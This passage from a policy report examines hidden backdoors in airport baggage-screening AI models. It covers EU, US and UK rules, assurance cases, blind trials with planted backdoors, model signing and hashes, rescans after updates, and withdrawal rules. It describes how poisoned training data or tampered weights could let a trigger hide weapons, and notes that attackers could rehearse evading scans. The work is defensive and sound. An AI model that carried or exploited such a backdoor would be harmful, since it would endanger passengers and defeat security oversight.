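The next table shows the results of combining screeners with a second detector, assuming that the main software misses every weapon because of a backdoor, the second detector independently misses 10 per cent, and screeners resolve every alarm correctly. In the last column, screeners miss 80 per cent of weapons instead of 20.

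| Arrangement | Weapons that get through, per 100: screeners catch 80% | Weapons that get through, per 100: screeners catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of cleared images viewed | 92 | 98 |
| Every image viewed | 20 | 80 |
| Second detector, 10% of cleared images viewed | about 9 | about 10 |
| Second detector, every image viewed | 2 | 8 |

In this example, a second, independent detector would help more than having screeners view every image, especially if the screeners perform badly. But an airport can have screeners start doing this almost immediately, while a second detector has to be bought, approved and installed, and its independence is hard to prove.

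### When to replace the model

After a single positive backdoor scan, which is probably a false alarm, the airport can have screeners view every image while specialists examine the result. This requires extra staff but no change to the software.

Replacing the model is the better choice when there is specific evidence of tampering, such as a small pattern that hides weapons in nearly every test image, an unexplained difference between the model file and the approved one, or a break-in at the supplier that reached the training systems. Replacement is also better if the supplier can't say where the model's data and starting weights came from and the airport wants to rely on alarm-only viewing.

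Repairing a model that cannot be cleared has few advantages over replacing it. A repaired model is a new version of the algorithm, so it needs a new ECAC test, just as an untested replacement does. After that test, the airport would still not know whether the backdoor was gone.

The replacement must not have the same problem. If somebody swapped the file at the airport or tampered with a recent update, reinstalling an earlier approved version may be enough, provided the airport can confirm that version is unchanged. If the training data or the pretrained weights are suspect, the supplier has to retrain without them, and earlier versions built from the same material are suspect too. If the airport no longer trusts the supplier, it needs another company's software, and with so few approved combinations that could mean buying new scanners.

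The airport should keep a copy of the old model and the scans it cleared. Investigators may later learn what the trigger was, and could then find out whether anybody used it.

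## What do aviation and AI rules require?

No public rule appears to require testing baggage-screening software for hidden triggers. European, American and British rules require good detection and reasonable security, and some recent AI rules mention poisoned training data.

### Three layers of European aviation law

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008) sets basic standards for aviation security. It makes the European Commission responsible for the details, including technical specifications and approval procedures for security equipment.

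The second layer is Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, in which the European Commission published many of those details. The third is Decision C(2015) 8005, which is not public. All three are binding.

The European Commission's 2023 amendment requires automated prohibited items detection (APID) software to be able to detect prohibited items in baggage and raise an alarm for them. The amendment gives no detection rate, and it leaves the details of the three APID standards to the unpublished decision. A backdoored model that finds nearly every weapon in ordinary bags would seem to satisfy the public wording.

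In February 2026, the European Commission tied more screening rules to the same decision, this time those for supplies delivered to aircraft and airports. Since October, anyone who screens these supplies with X-ray equipment has had to follow an attachment to the decision.

European law also requires routine testing of each piece of security equipment. Where an airport combines several pieces, each must meet its standard both alone and in combination. This matters for APID software because it works only with an explosives scanner. But a routine test with an ordinary test item would give the same result for a clean model and a backdoored one.

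The 2015 regulation also has cybersecurity rules, which require airports to identify their critical computer systems and protect them from attack. This could help prevent someone from swapping the model file on site. But airports don't always meet their existing duties. The European Commission's 2025 airport inspections found that cybersecurity was among the areas needing improvement. The Commission had seven full-time aviation security inspectors that year, supported by about 70 national auditors, and carried out 12 initial airport inspections.

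### What one country could require on its own

An EU country could order a backdoor test without waiting for a European rule. The 2008 regulation allows member states to apply stricter measures than the common standards if they base them on a risk assessment. The measures must be relevant, objective, non-discriminatory and proportional to the risk, and the country must inform the Commission. The Netherlands, for example, has detection requirements for Smiths Detection's software that go beyond the common standard.

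A pass-or-fail scan would be hard to justify as proportional. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean models, and the errors were independent from one version to the next, a supplier that submitted ten clean updates would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one rejection (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The scan might not look very objective either, because nobody has published a test of these tools on baggage models.

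A rule would be easier to defend if it gave a government laboratory access to the model and treated a positive backdoor scan as a reason to investigate. The supplier would lose some secrecy, but a false alarm wouldn't automatically exclude it from the market.

The law is clearer about what happens after somebody discovers a backdoor. A member state that has reason to believe a breach has compromised aviation security must ensure prompt action to correct it. Other countries using the same software would need to learn of the problem quickly, and the Commission reports that proposals for an EU system for reporting security occurrences were made in 2025.

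### Why the AI Act doesn't apply directly

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Of the AI systems it allows, those it classifies as high-risk face the strictest rules. Some systems are classified this way because they are part of a product already regulated by other EU laws, which Annex I lists in two sections.

For products under Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. For products under Section B, lawmakers chose to put the requirements into the product law itself. The amended list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* includes the 2008 aviation security regulation as point 13, the first entry in Section B.

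The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, spells out the consequence. For high-risk systems in Section B products, only these parts of the Act apply in full:

- **Article 6(1)**, which determines whether the system is high-risk.
- **Article 60a**, which concerns testing in real-world conditions.
- **Articles 102 to 112**, which amend other EU laws, set transition rules for systems already on the market and provide for later reviews of the Act.

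This list does not include the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 on risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The maker of a baggage detector therefore has no direct duty under the AI Act to protect it from poisoned data.

Those requirements can affect baggage software only through aviation law. The text on the European Commission's *Article 102* page adds a sentence to the 2008 aviation regulation, under which the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed measures on the specifications, approval and use of security equipment involving AI.

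The duty in that sentence falls on the Commission, not on suppliers or airports. The Commission has to consider the requirements but doesn't have to copy them, and it has no deadline for writing new measures. The introduction to the 2026 amendment says more definitely that the Section B laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". Such an introduction helps courts interpret a law but doesn't itself create duties.

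The same amendment moved machinery to Section B as well, but ordered the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers set no similar deadline for aviation security.

The aviation security wording in Article 102 covers security equipment with any kind of AI system. The parallel changes to the EU's aviation *safety* law are narrower, because they concern only AI systems that are "safety components". The 2026 amendment narrowed that term, so systems meant solely for convenience, automation or efficient service don't perform a safety function under the new definition. If Article 102 used the same term, a supplier might try to present APID software as a way to speed up the queue, although its purpose is to find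 weapons and its failure could endanger passengers.

### The dates after the 2026 changes

Until July 2026, the last of the AI Act's rules were due to take effect in August 2027. Lawmakers postponed the main requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for baggage software |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Articles 102 to 110 | The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account in new rules for security equipment with AI |
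| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, a separate list | No direct effect on software that qualifies only through Annex I |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I | The classification rule applies, but Articles 8 to 15 still don't apply directly |
| No date set | Aviation rules that incorporate those requirements | Suppliers would have to comply |

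The Commission adopted its 2023 rules on APID software and its February 2026 amendment before the first date, which has now passed. It will have to apply Article 102 the next time it changes the specifications for AI in security equipment. The Commission is also working on a new "baseline" for aviation security that would make fuller use of technology, and this would be a natural occasion to apply the article.

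Until then, Article 60a allows a country to test such systems in real conditions but doesn't require it to. The country would first have to adopt detailed rules for the testing and notify the Commission. The tests are meant to check whether a system meets Articles 8 to 15, so a government could include resistance to poisoning.

### What the AI Act asks for on poisoning

Any future aviation rule on backdoors would probably start from Article 15(5), which deals with cybersecurity. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Developers must take measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", these include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

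- **Data poisoning**, in which somebody manipulates the training data.
- **Model poisoning**, in which somebody manipulates pretrained components that the developer uses in training.
- **Adversarial examples**.
- **Attacks on confidentiality**, which extract information that should stay private.

The list also includes model flaws. Data and model poisoning are two of the main ways to plant a backdoor, so the article covers part of the problem. But it doesn't mention backdoors by name or prescribe a test of the finished model. A developer could argue that it detects poisoning by recording every change to the data and having a second person review each one. Whether that is enough depends on what "appropriate" means for a baggage scanner, which official standards may eventually settle.

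The definition of model poisoning would cover tampered weights that a developer downloads and trains further, but it does not clearly cover edits to the finished model. The general duty to resist outside interference would cover such edits by an intruder. It is harder to apply to an employee with permission to change the model, who is neither unauthorised nor, in the ordinary sense, a third party. The duty to guard against data poisoning is not limited to unauthorised third parties, so it would apply to an employee who tampered with the images.

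A larger problem is that the duty falls on the developer. This works if the developer is honest and the attacker is someone else, but a dishonest developer would be checking its own work. For baggage software, an outside laboratory would have to do at least part of the checking.

The Commission would have to adapt other parts of Article 15 before using them for aviation security. For example, developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but aviation authorities keep detection rates secret. The article's advice on errors and faults would be easier to apply. It lists backup systems as one way to make AI more robust, which could support a future requirement for a second detector.

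### The proposed Cybersecurity Act

The current Cybersecurity Act, from 2019, governs the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a system of voluntary certificates. On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace it with *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), which would add powers over suppliers. The proposal will become binding only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt it.

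The proposal defines a high-risk supplier as one based in a country that poses cybersecurity concerns, or controlled by such a country, its companies or its citizens. The EU would first identify these countries. It would then gather evidence about which assets are critical and which measures would be proportionate, and study the economic effects before imposing any measures. The Commission says separate proposals for the EU's next long-term budget already require excluding high-risk suppliers.

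These powers are meant for what the Commission calls non-technical risks, such as a foreign government putting pressure on a company. They could affect who may sell scanners, one of the main concerns in the EU's risk assessment of detection equipment. But the Commission proposes no test for backdoors in detection models, and certification would remain voluntary.

The Commission argues that different national rules fragment the European market and leave some countries more vulnerable than others, with effects that can spread across borders. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, objected that Europe would be excluding suppliers based on their country of origin rather than on evidence and technical standards. It said this would violate world trade rules and the EU principles of fairness and proportionality.

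Huawei has an obvious commercial interest, but the objection has some merit for baggage software because a supplier's nationality is weak evidence about any particular model. However, current tools can't reliably show that a model has no backdoor, so a government that waited for technical proof might never act. Supplier restrictions and technical checks address different parts of the risk, and the proposal includes only supplier restrictions.

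### The United States

The TSA sets detection requirements for American checkpoints and has equipment tested before buying it. A product usually goes through a Department of Homeland Security laboratory, which measures how well it detects threats, and then through tests of how it works with TSA's other systems and staff. Airport trials follow, and successful products can join a list from which the agency buys. The detection requirements are secret, as in Europe, and no public rule requires searching a model for backdoors.

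The TSA could add a backdoor test more easily than a European regulator could. It buys and operates most of the checkpoint equipment, so it can demand access to a model's weights in a contract without a new law. The US government also has more experience with such tests than most buyers, since IARPA spent years developing them in the TrojAI programme.

A White House memorandum, M-25-21, sets general rules for AI in federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to put its safeguards in place. It is binding on agencies, though not directly on their suppliers. An AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. For these uses an agency must, among other things:

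- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- assess its likely effects;
- monitor it in use;
- train the people who operate it and ensure suitable human oversight.

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, publishes an inventory of its AI uses and has to identify the high-impact ones. For baggage software, the classification should depend partly on whether an officer looks at the images. If the software alone clears a bag, its output is the principal basis for that decision. If an officer views every image, the department could argue that the officer makes the decision, although an officer who relies heavily on the boxes the software draws may add little independent judgement.

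Even a high-impact classification wouldn't guarantee a useful backdoor test. The memorandum requires testing, but not specifically a search for triggers. An agency without access to the model or its data may instead rely on black-box tests. If those tests used ordinary bags, they would have the same weakness as a laboratory detection test.

### British and international guidance

Britain kept its own copies of the EU's 2008 and 2015 regulations when it left. The Department for Transport has prepared an instrument, linked to the Aviation Security Regulations 2026, to revoke the 2008 regulation and what remains of the 2015 one. The EU's new sentence about AI in security equipment was never part of British law, because the EU added it after Britain left.

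Britain's most relevant AI document is the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the government published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to the end of its life. ETSI, a European standards organisation, based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code later that year, followed by a European standard, EN 304 223. These are also voluntary for airports and suppliers, but a buyer can make any of the three documents binding by including it in a contract.

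Under the code, developers should consider data poisoning when they assess threats, and should document where their training data came from. They should test a system's security before release and treat a major update as a new version that needs testing again. Operators should watch for unexpected behaviour, which may indicate poisoning.

Developers who follow the code publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. ECAC's public list does not include hashes. With the published hash, an airport could check whether its scanner runs the file the supplier released. It could check whether the laboratory tested that same file only if the laboratory had also recorded the hash.

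The code doesn't require a backdoor scan. A general security test could include one, but a tester could also spend the whole time on passwords, network connections and ordinary software flaws.

The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues treats backdoor poisoning as a separate kind of attack and describes defences that clean the training data, reconstruct the trigger or inspect the trained model. It is the only one of these documents that describes how to search a finished model for a backdoor. But NIST wrote it to establish common terms and explain the state of research, so it does not set a pass mark or require anyone to run a test.

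### The missing test

The most detailed guidance on backdoors is therefore voluntary, while the binding rules for baggage software don't publicly mention them:

| Rule or document | Status | Closest it comes to a backdoor test |
|---|---|---|
| EU aviation security regulations | Binding | Detection standards, routine testing and cybersecurity |
| Decision C(2015) 8005 | Binding, unpublished | Not publicly known |
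| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding from August 2028 for Section A products, but only "taken into account" for security equipment | Measures to detect poisoning, where appropriate |
| Cybersecurity Act 2 | Proposed | Restrictions on high-risk suppliers |
| White House memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on US agencies | Testing before use, for high-impact AI |
| British code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Security testing, records of data sources and hashes |
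| NIST catalogue | Voluntary | Descriptions of search methods |

Regulators have practical reasons for leaving this gap. A compulsory test needs a method that different laboratories can apply with the same result, and nobody has published one for baggage models. The laboratories are also busy. The Commission postponed an October 2025 deadline for new chemical-detection algorithms by at least a year because the European laboratories hadn't finished testing them. Adding a backdoor search to each APID test could delay improvements that find more real weapons.

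Those reasons don't apply to simpler requirements. For instance, a regulator could require suppliers to give the laboratory a copy of the exact model under test, without deciding which scanning tool is best. The laboratory could then examine the copy when better tools appear.

### Secrecy and its critics

The unpublished decision may already address tampering. The 2008 regulation generally requires the Commission to publish measures that directly affect passengers, but it classifies detailed measures that contain sensitive security information. It also limits access to national security programmes to operators and others with a need to know.

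Regulators have a strong case for keeping detection rates secret, since terrorists could use them to choose a weapon. Terrorists could also use a list of the test weapons to look for one the laboratories had left out.

Critics answer that secrecy keeps out the people most likely to find a flaw. Mowery and colleagues traced many of the weaknesses in the retired body scanner they studied to designers who hadn't thought like an attacker. Outside researchers routinely think this way, but they need access to the equipment to examine it, and to the requirements to check whether it complies.

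Classifying the test requirements also keeps information about backdoors from the airports that buy the systems. National authorities may share the requirements with manufacturers that need them, so a dishonest employee at a supplier could know more about the test than an airport's buyer does. The buyer can't tell whether any laboratory has searched the model for backdoors.

The requirement could be published without revealing the sensitive details. The names of the scanning tools and the alarm thresholds should stay confidential, because an attacker could use them to rehearse an attack. Knowing that laboratories search each model for backdoors would do little to help an attacker, who would have to allow for that possibility anyway. If laboratories don't search for backdoors, airports would learn from the publication of that fact that they need to arrange their own search.

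## What should be checked from purchase to each update?

An airport can't prove that a baggage model has no backdoor, but it can decide in advance what evidence it needs to rely on the model. Engineers organise such evidence in an assurance case. The 2025 thesis *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* quotes a standard that defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will work as intended for a defined use in a defined environment.

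### A claim, its evidence and the remaining doubts

Suppose an airport wants to buy Version 5.0 of a prohibited-items model. The assurance case should start with the main claim that the risk of a hidden trigger letting a weapon through is low enough for this airport to use Version 5.0 on its CT scanners with alarm-only viewing. No available test could support the stronger claim that Version 5.0 has no backdoor. The same model would need less evidence in a lane where screeners view every image.

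The airport then divides the main claim into smaller ones that somebody can check:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tampered with the training | Records of images, labels and pretrained weights | A dishonest supplier could falsify the records |
| Version 5.0 shows no sign of a backdoor | A scan that found most planted backdoors in similar models | The scan may miss other kinds of backdoor |
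| The scanners run the file that the laboratory examined | A digital signature and a matching hash | The file may have had a backdoor all along |
| The airport would notice a failure and respond | Regular tests, stored images and a withdrawal rule | A rare trigger may not appear before an attack |

People who write an assurance case usually want the product to pass, so they may overlook evidence against it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter version of the method, therefore asks them to search for and record every reason a claim might be false, called a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a claim that monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day. Before deployment, the developer must show that a defeater is mistaken, reduce the problem or accept it as a remaining risk.

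One reason to doubt the safety case for Version 5.0 is that the supplier's records may be false. Scanning the finished model for backdoors reduces that doubt, and having screeners view a random share of the images the system has cleared reduces the harm if the scan misses something. Someone must accept the remaining risk, preferably a named security official who doesn't benefit from shorter queues.

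Official guidance covers many of the checks, though not specifically for baggage scanners. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (March 2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), has the backing of cybersecurity agencies in eight countries, including New Zealand. Neither document describes a trial with planted backdoors or sets rules for rescanning and withdrawing a baggage model. The proposals for those checks are inferences from the weaknesses of current scans and laboratory tests.

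### Before purchase: where the model came from

The supplier should first show what went into Version 5.0. NSA recommends a signed log that lets people add entries but not secretly change old ones. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and even permanently cropping an image requires a new entry. If the log fails its security check before a training run, the developer should stop and look for changes.

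The record for a scan of a knife in a suitcase could list the scanner used, who packed the bag, who labelled the knife and any later changes. A record for pretrained weights could list the publisher, version, download date and hash. NCSC-NZ recommends that organisations require such an inventory, called an AI bill of materials.

NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring dataset and model providers to certify that their products are free from *known* compromised data. An honest provider could still certify a poisoned dataset if nobody had discovered the poisoning.

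An independent laboratory could then audit the labels. Its staff would label a random sample of scans without seeing the original labels, then compare the two sets. Mistakes spread evenly across the collection probably come from carelessness. If most of the mistakes are in one person's work, or in scans of bags that share an unusual feature, the laboratory should investigate.

A label audit can't find every poisoned image, because in a clean-label attack the attacker changes training images but leaves their labels correct (NIST, 2025). These attacks usually require more poisoned images than attacks with false labels. Tools that look for unusual training images may find some of the poisoned ones, but NIST warns that they work less well against stealthy poisoning.

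In principle, the laboratory could also rebuild the model. NCSC-NZ suggests that developers release a model's components with build instructions, so that a user can recreate the model and compare it with the original. This would be difficult for a baggage model, because training usually involves random choices and a second run may produce different weights. The two hashes would then differ even if nobody had tampered with either model. The laboratory could still compare how the two models behave.

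The airport has to secure access to all this before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. NCSC-NZ recommends considering audit rights in contracts with AI suppliers. For a backdoor scan, the contract would need more specific terms:

- The supplier gives an independent laboratory the exact model file, its weights and the scores of all candidate boxes.
- The laboratory works on computers without an internet connection, at a site that the supplier doesn't control.
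- The airport receives the results but not the weights or training images.
- The supplier doesn't learn which scanning tools the laboratory uses.
- The supplier keeps the training data, and the laboratory may scan the model again later.

The choice of site protects both the airport and the supplier. If the testing took place at the supplier's offices, an employee might see the scanning tools and later practise evading them. If it took place at the airport, the supplier would risk exposing its model to people who don't need access to it. A single airport may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, so a group of airports or a national authority would be better able to negotiate them.

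### At acceptance: a trial with planted backdoors

If a scan of Version 5.0 finds no backdoor, the airport needs to know how often that scan misses backdoors in baggage models. NCSC-NZ says it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work and tells users to assess the tools before relying on them. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated "red team", which attacks systems to find weaknesses, or a certification body test models before critical use.

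A laboratory could assess the scan by planting backdoors itself:

1. **Train the models.** The laboratory uses the supplier's design and baggage scans it trusts to train, for example, 40 clean models and 40 backdoored ones. It doesn't start from the supplier's finished weights, because a backdoor in those could end up in the "clean" models too.
2. **Check them.** Staff confirm that the backdoors work and that both groups find weapons about equally well in ordinary bags. Otherwise, the scan might merely be separating good detectors from poor ones.
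3. **Fix the settings.** The scanning team chooses its settings and alarm limit on a separate set of models.
4. **Hide the answers.** The team receives the 80 models under code numbers, much as TrojAI tested tools on withheld models. Version 5.0 can be the 81st, so the team doesn't know which model is the product.
5. **Count.** After the team has submitted its results, the laboratory reveals which models had backdoors.

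If the scan flags 36 of the 40 backdoored models, its measured sensitivity is 90 per cent. The true figure could be higher or lower, and a bigger trial narrows the range:

| Backdoored models in the trial | Models found | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60–98% |
| 40 | 36 | 77–96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% |

The clean models are just as necessary, because a scan that flagged every model would have perfect sensitivity. If the scan wrongly flags 2 of the 40 clean models, its measured false-positive rate is 5 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 17 per cent.

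How much a clean result lowers the estimated risk of a backdoor depends on the test's true sensitivity. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, a clean result divides a small starting risk by about 4 if the sensitivity is 77 per cent, by 9.5 if it is 90 per cent and by 24 if it is 96 per cent.

These figures can't come from results on photographs, because sensitivity depends on the models as well as the tool. Reese and colleagues found that a method that worked for one type of AI often failed for another, as in the move from images to language, and that adapting it took a lot of work. Moving from photographs to bag scans is a smaller step, but tools such as DistScan depend heavily on their settings, and nobody can choose the right settings for bags without baggage models to try them on.

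The trial covers only the kinds of backdoor that the laboratory planted. An attacker who had practised against the scan could build a backdoor that evades it much better than the planted ones, so the assurance case should state which kinds the trial included.

No published price for such a trial appears to exist. Suppose that training one model takes 200 hours on a graphics processor at $3 an hour. Each model would then cost $600, and 80 models would cost $48,000. A separate set of 80 for choosing the settings would double that. Some kinds of weight analysis would cost far more. NIST notes that one method needs thousands of example models just to train the detection tool. At the same rate, 2,000 models would cost $1.2 million.

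Staff and scans could easily cost more than computing. The laboratory needs specialists and many scans of weapons in packed bags. It also has to guard the backdoored models or destroy them afterwards, because an attacker could use them to rehearse an attack. Paying for a separate trial at each airport would make little sense. Several countries could share one trial for each model design, as they already share the results of detection tests.

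### At installation: is this the same file?

When a technician loads Version 5.0 onto the airport's scanners, the airport has to confirm that it is the version the laboratory examined. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for this. The supplier calculates a hash for every file in the model, lists the hashes, and signs the list with its private key. The airport checks the signature with the matching public key and recalculates the hashes from the files it received.

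If somebody changes a file, its hash no longer matches the one in the signed list, and if they also change the list, the signature check fails. Signing the whole package is safer than checking only the weights, because other files can also affect detection. For instance, raising the alarm threshold from 0.50 to 0.99 in a settings file could hide most weapons.

A valid signature shows that the files came from whoever holds the supplier's key and that nobody has changed them since. To confirm that these are the files the laboratory tested, the airport also needs the laboratory's own record of the hashes. If the supplier converts the model to run faster on the scanner's processor, this creates a new file with a new hash, so the laboratory should examine the converted version.

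Neither check shows that the model is free of a backdoor. NCSC-NZ warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. If an employee planted a backdoor before the supplier signed Version 5.0, the signature would be valid and every hash would match. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims to build towards tamper-proof records about models, and Maruseac and colleagues say signed records could include details such as training data sources. Such records would help investigators, but the supplier could still sign a false statement.

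If the supplier's software calculates the hash on the scanner, a tampered version could report the expected value. An airport technician should therefore read the files with a separate tool or use hardware that blocks unapproved software from starting. NCSC-NZ recommends this kind of hardware check, called verified boot, for AI systems generally.

The airport should repeat the comparison after each maintenance visit. EU aviation rules already require background checks for people with administrator rights or unsupervised, unrestricted access to critical security systems, but someone who passes a background check can still carry an infected USB stick. Independent checks need trained staff, and the NIS Cooperation Group found that no EU customs administration had developed its own capacity to repair and maintain detection equipment. Airports that likewise rely entirely on the manufacturer may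 need an outside technician to do the checks.

### At each update: what to scan again

A few months later, the supplier offers Version 5.1. The NIS Cooperation Group considers updates the hardest source of hidden access to manage, because only manufacturers control the software. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new one before use. The NSA says developers should verify a model again whenever they introduce new data or user feedback.

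These recommendations don't specify when to repeat a backdoor scan. A workable rule could depend on what changed:

| Change | Check before use |
|---|---|
| Any new weights, even after a small amount of retraining | Detection test and backdoor scan |
| New pretrained weights or a new source of images | The same, plus an audit of the new records |
| A new model design | The same as for new weights, plus a new trial with planted backdoors |
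| A different alarm threshold | Detection test and a check that the weights have the same hash |
| New software for building or preparing the images | Detection test and a review of the code |
| A new screen layout | A check that the model files have the same hashes |

The amount of retraining is a poor guide to the risk, since a small change to the weights could add a backdoor. Retraining also may not remove an existing one. When ECAC lists a change as not affecting detection, an airport could use hashes to confirm that the model stayed the same.

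A new threshold doesn't need a backdoor scan because it doesn't change the model's weights. New image software is riskier than it may seem because it changes the model's input, and an attacker could hide code in the software that responds to a trigger.

For most updates, a scan lasting a few days should be short compared with the rest of the process, though security staff may object that it delays improvements. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that new American detection standards took two to seven years to reach airports as working technology.

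An urgent update is harder to handle. If police find a new type of plastic gun that Version 5.0 misses, waiting a week to scan Version 5.1 for backdoors leaves a known weakness open to guard against an unlikely one. The airport could install Version 5.1 immediately and have screeners view every image until the backdoor scan is finished.

The airport could also run both versions and raise an alarm if either finds a weapon. A backdoor added in Version 5.1 then couldn't suppress an alarm from Version 5.0. A backdoor in both versions would still work, but the airport could detect the new gun and still find everything the old version could.

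Frequent updates also make an occasional false positive likely. Without an agreed way to investigate positive results, staff may learn to ignore them, or the supplier may send fewer updates.

### In service: does the equipment still work?

Equipment that passed every test at purchase may get worse with age. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that neither TSA's certification before deployment nor screeners' regular calibration ensured that machines still met detection requirements. When the Department of Homeland Security tested a sample of deployed explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners in 2015 and 2016, some no longer met those requirements.

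TSA adopted a policy for reviewing deployed equipment in 2020 and revised it in 2023 to set the normal interval between reviews at two to three years. GAO accepted the policy but still considers its recommendation to carry out the reviews only partially addressed. It had concerns about the amount of test data and the lack of specific test plans for body scanners and CT systems. In February 2026 TSA said it had developed and carried out plans for both and would provide the results, which GAO planned to assess.

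The audit is a good reason not to treat approval as permanent, although GAO was concerned with declining performance rather than sabotage, and the machines that failed in 2015 and 2016 didn't search images for weapons. TSA's solution is to measure parts of the detection process, such as image quality, because it can't use live explosives or simulants in these tests. This limit matters for baggage models, which could miss a knife even in a perfect image.

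Weapons should be easier to test directly. Airport staff could send the same set of bags, with real knives and disabled guns inside, through every scanner each week. They should record the model's scores as well as its alarms. If a knife's score falls from 0.93 to 0.55, the knife still raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.50, so the alarm record alone would not show the change.

The NSA recommends continuous monitoring and suggests that slow changes in performance are more likely to come from changing input, and sudden ones from an attack. Such monitoring could catch a faulty update or clumsy tampering. But a backdoor with a rare trigger would not change the weekly results, so the airport also needs a way to look back at bags the model has already cleared.

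### Keeping the images of cleared bags

An airport could store cleared scans and run a newer model on them later. The cost depends mainly on how long it keeps them. If it screens 30,000 bags a day and each scan takes up 100 megabytes, it would need 3 terabytes of storage per day of scans, or 270 terabytes for 90 days, which is well within the capacity of an ordinary data centre.

Reviewing the false alarms also takes time. If the newer model flags 1 per cent of those 2.7 million scans, screeners have 27,000 images to view. At ten seconds each, that is 75 hours, or about two weeks' work for one person.

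Rechecking stored scans with a newer model can show whether the installed model misses weapons, although the bags will have left long before. The newer model should come from a different source, because an update from the same supplier could contain the same backdoor. Each scan should be stored with the date, the scanner and the hash of the model that cleared it, so that investigators can tell which version failed.

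If reviewers find several missed weapons, they can look for something else the bags have in common. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on a working model back to the training images that caused it. This would help only if the supplier still had the training data, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it.

Luggage scans can reveal private things about passengers, so the airport should restrict access to them, leave out names and delete them after a fixed period. But the NIS Cooperation Group warns that keeping data for only a short time can make it difficult to find the source of a problem.

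### Deciding in advance when to withdraw the model

These checks are of little use unless somebody has the authority to act on the results. NCSC-NZ recommends an incident response plan for the AI supply chain and says suppliers should report incidents when they discover them. For a baggage model, the plan could include a withdrawal rule that the airport and its national authority agree on before installation:

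| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The hash on a scanner doesn't match the approved one | Stop using the model on that scanner and preserve its files and recent scans |
| A backdoor scan gives a positive result | View every image while the laboratory investigates |
| The laboratory reproduces the suspected backdoor on a real scanner | Withdraw that version everywhere and warn other countries |
| The supplier reports a break-in to its training systems | Accept no updates and view every image until the laboratory has examined the installed version |
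| The supplier refuses access for a new scan | End alarm-only viewing after a fixed deadline |

A security official should make the decision, since a manager responsible for waiting times would have a reason to delay it.

The airport must also be able to operate without the model. At ten seconds an image, viewing all 30,000 bags takes about 83 hours of screeners' time a day. Viewing a random tenth takes about 8 hours, plus the time needed for alarms. An airport that has cut its staff to the number needed to view only the bags that raise alarms could need dozens of extra screeners at short notice. If it cannot get them, it will be under strong pressure to keep using a model it no longer trusts.
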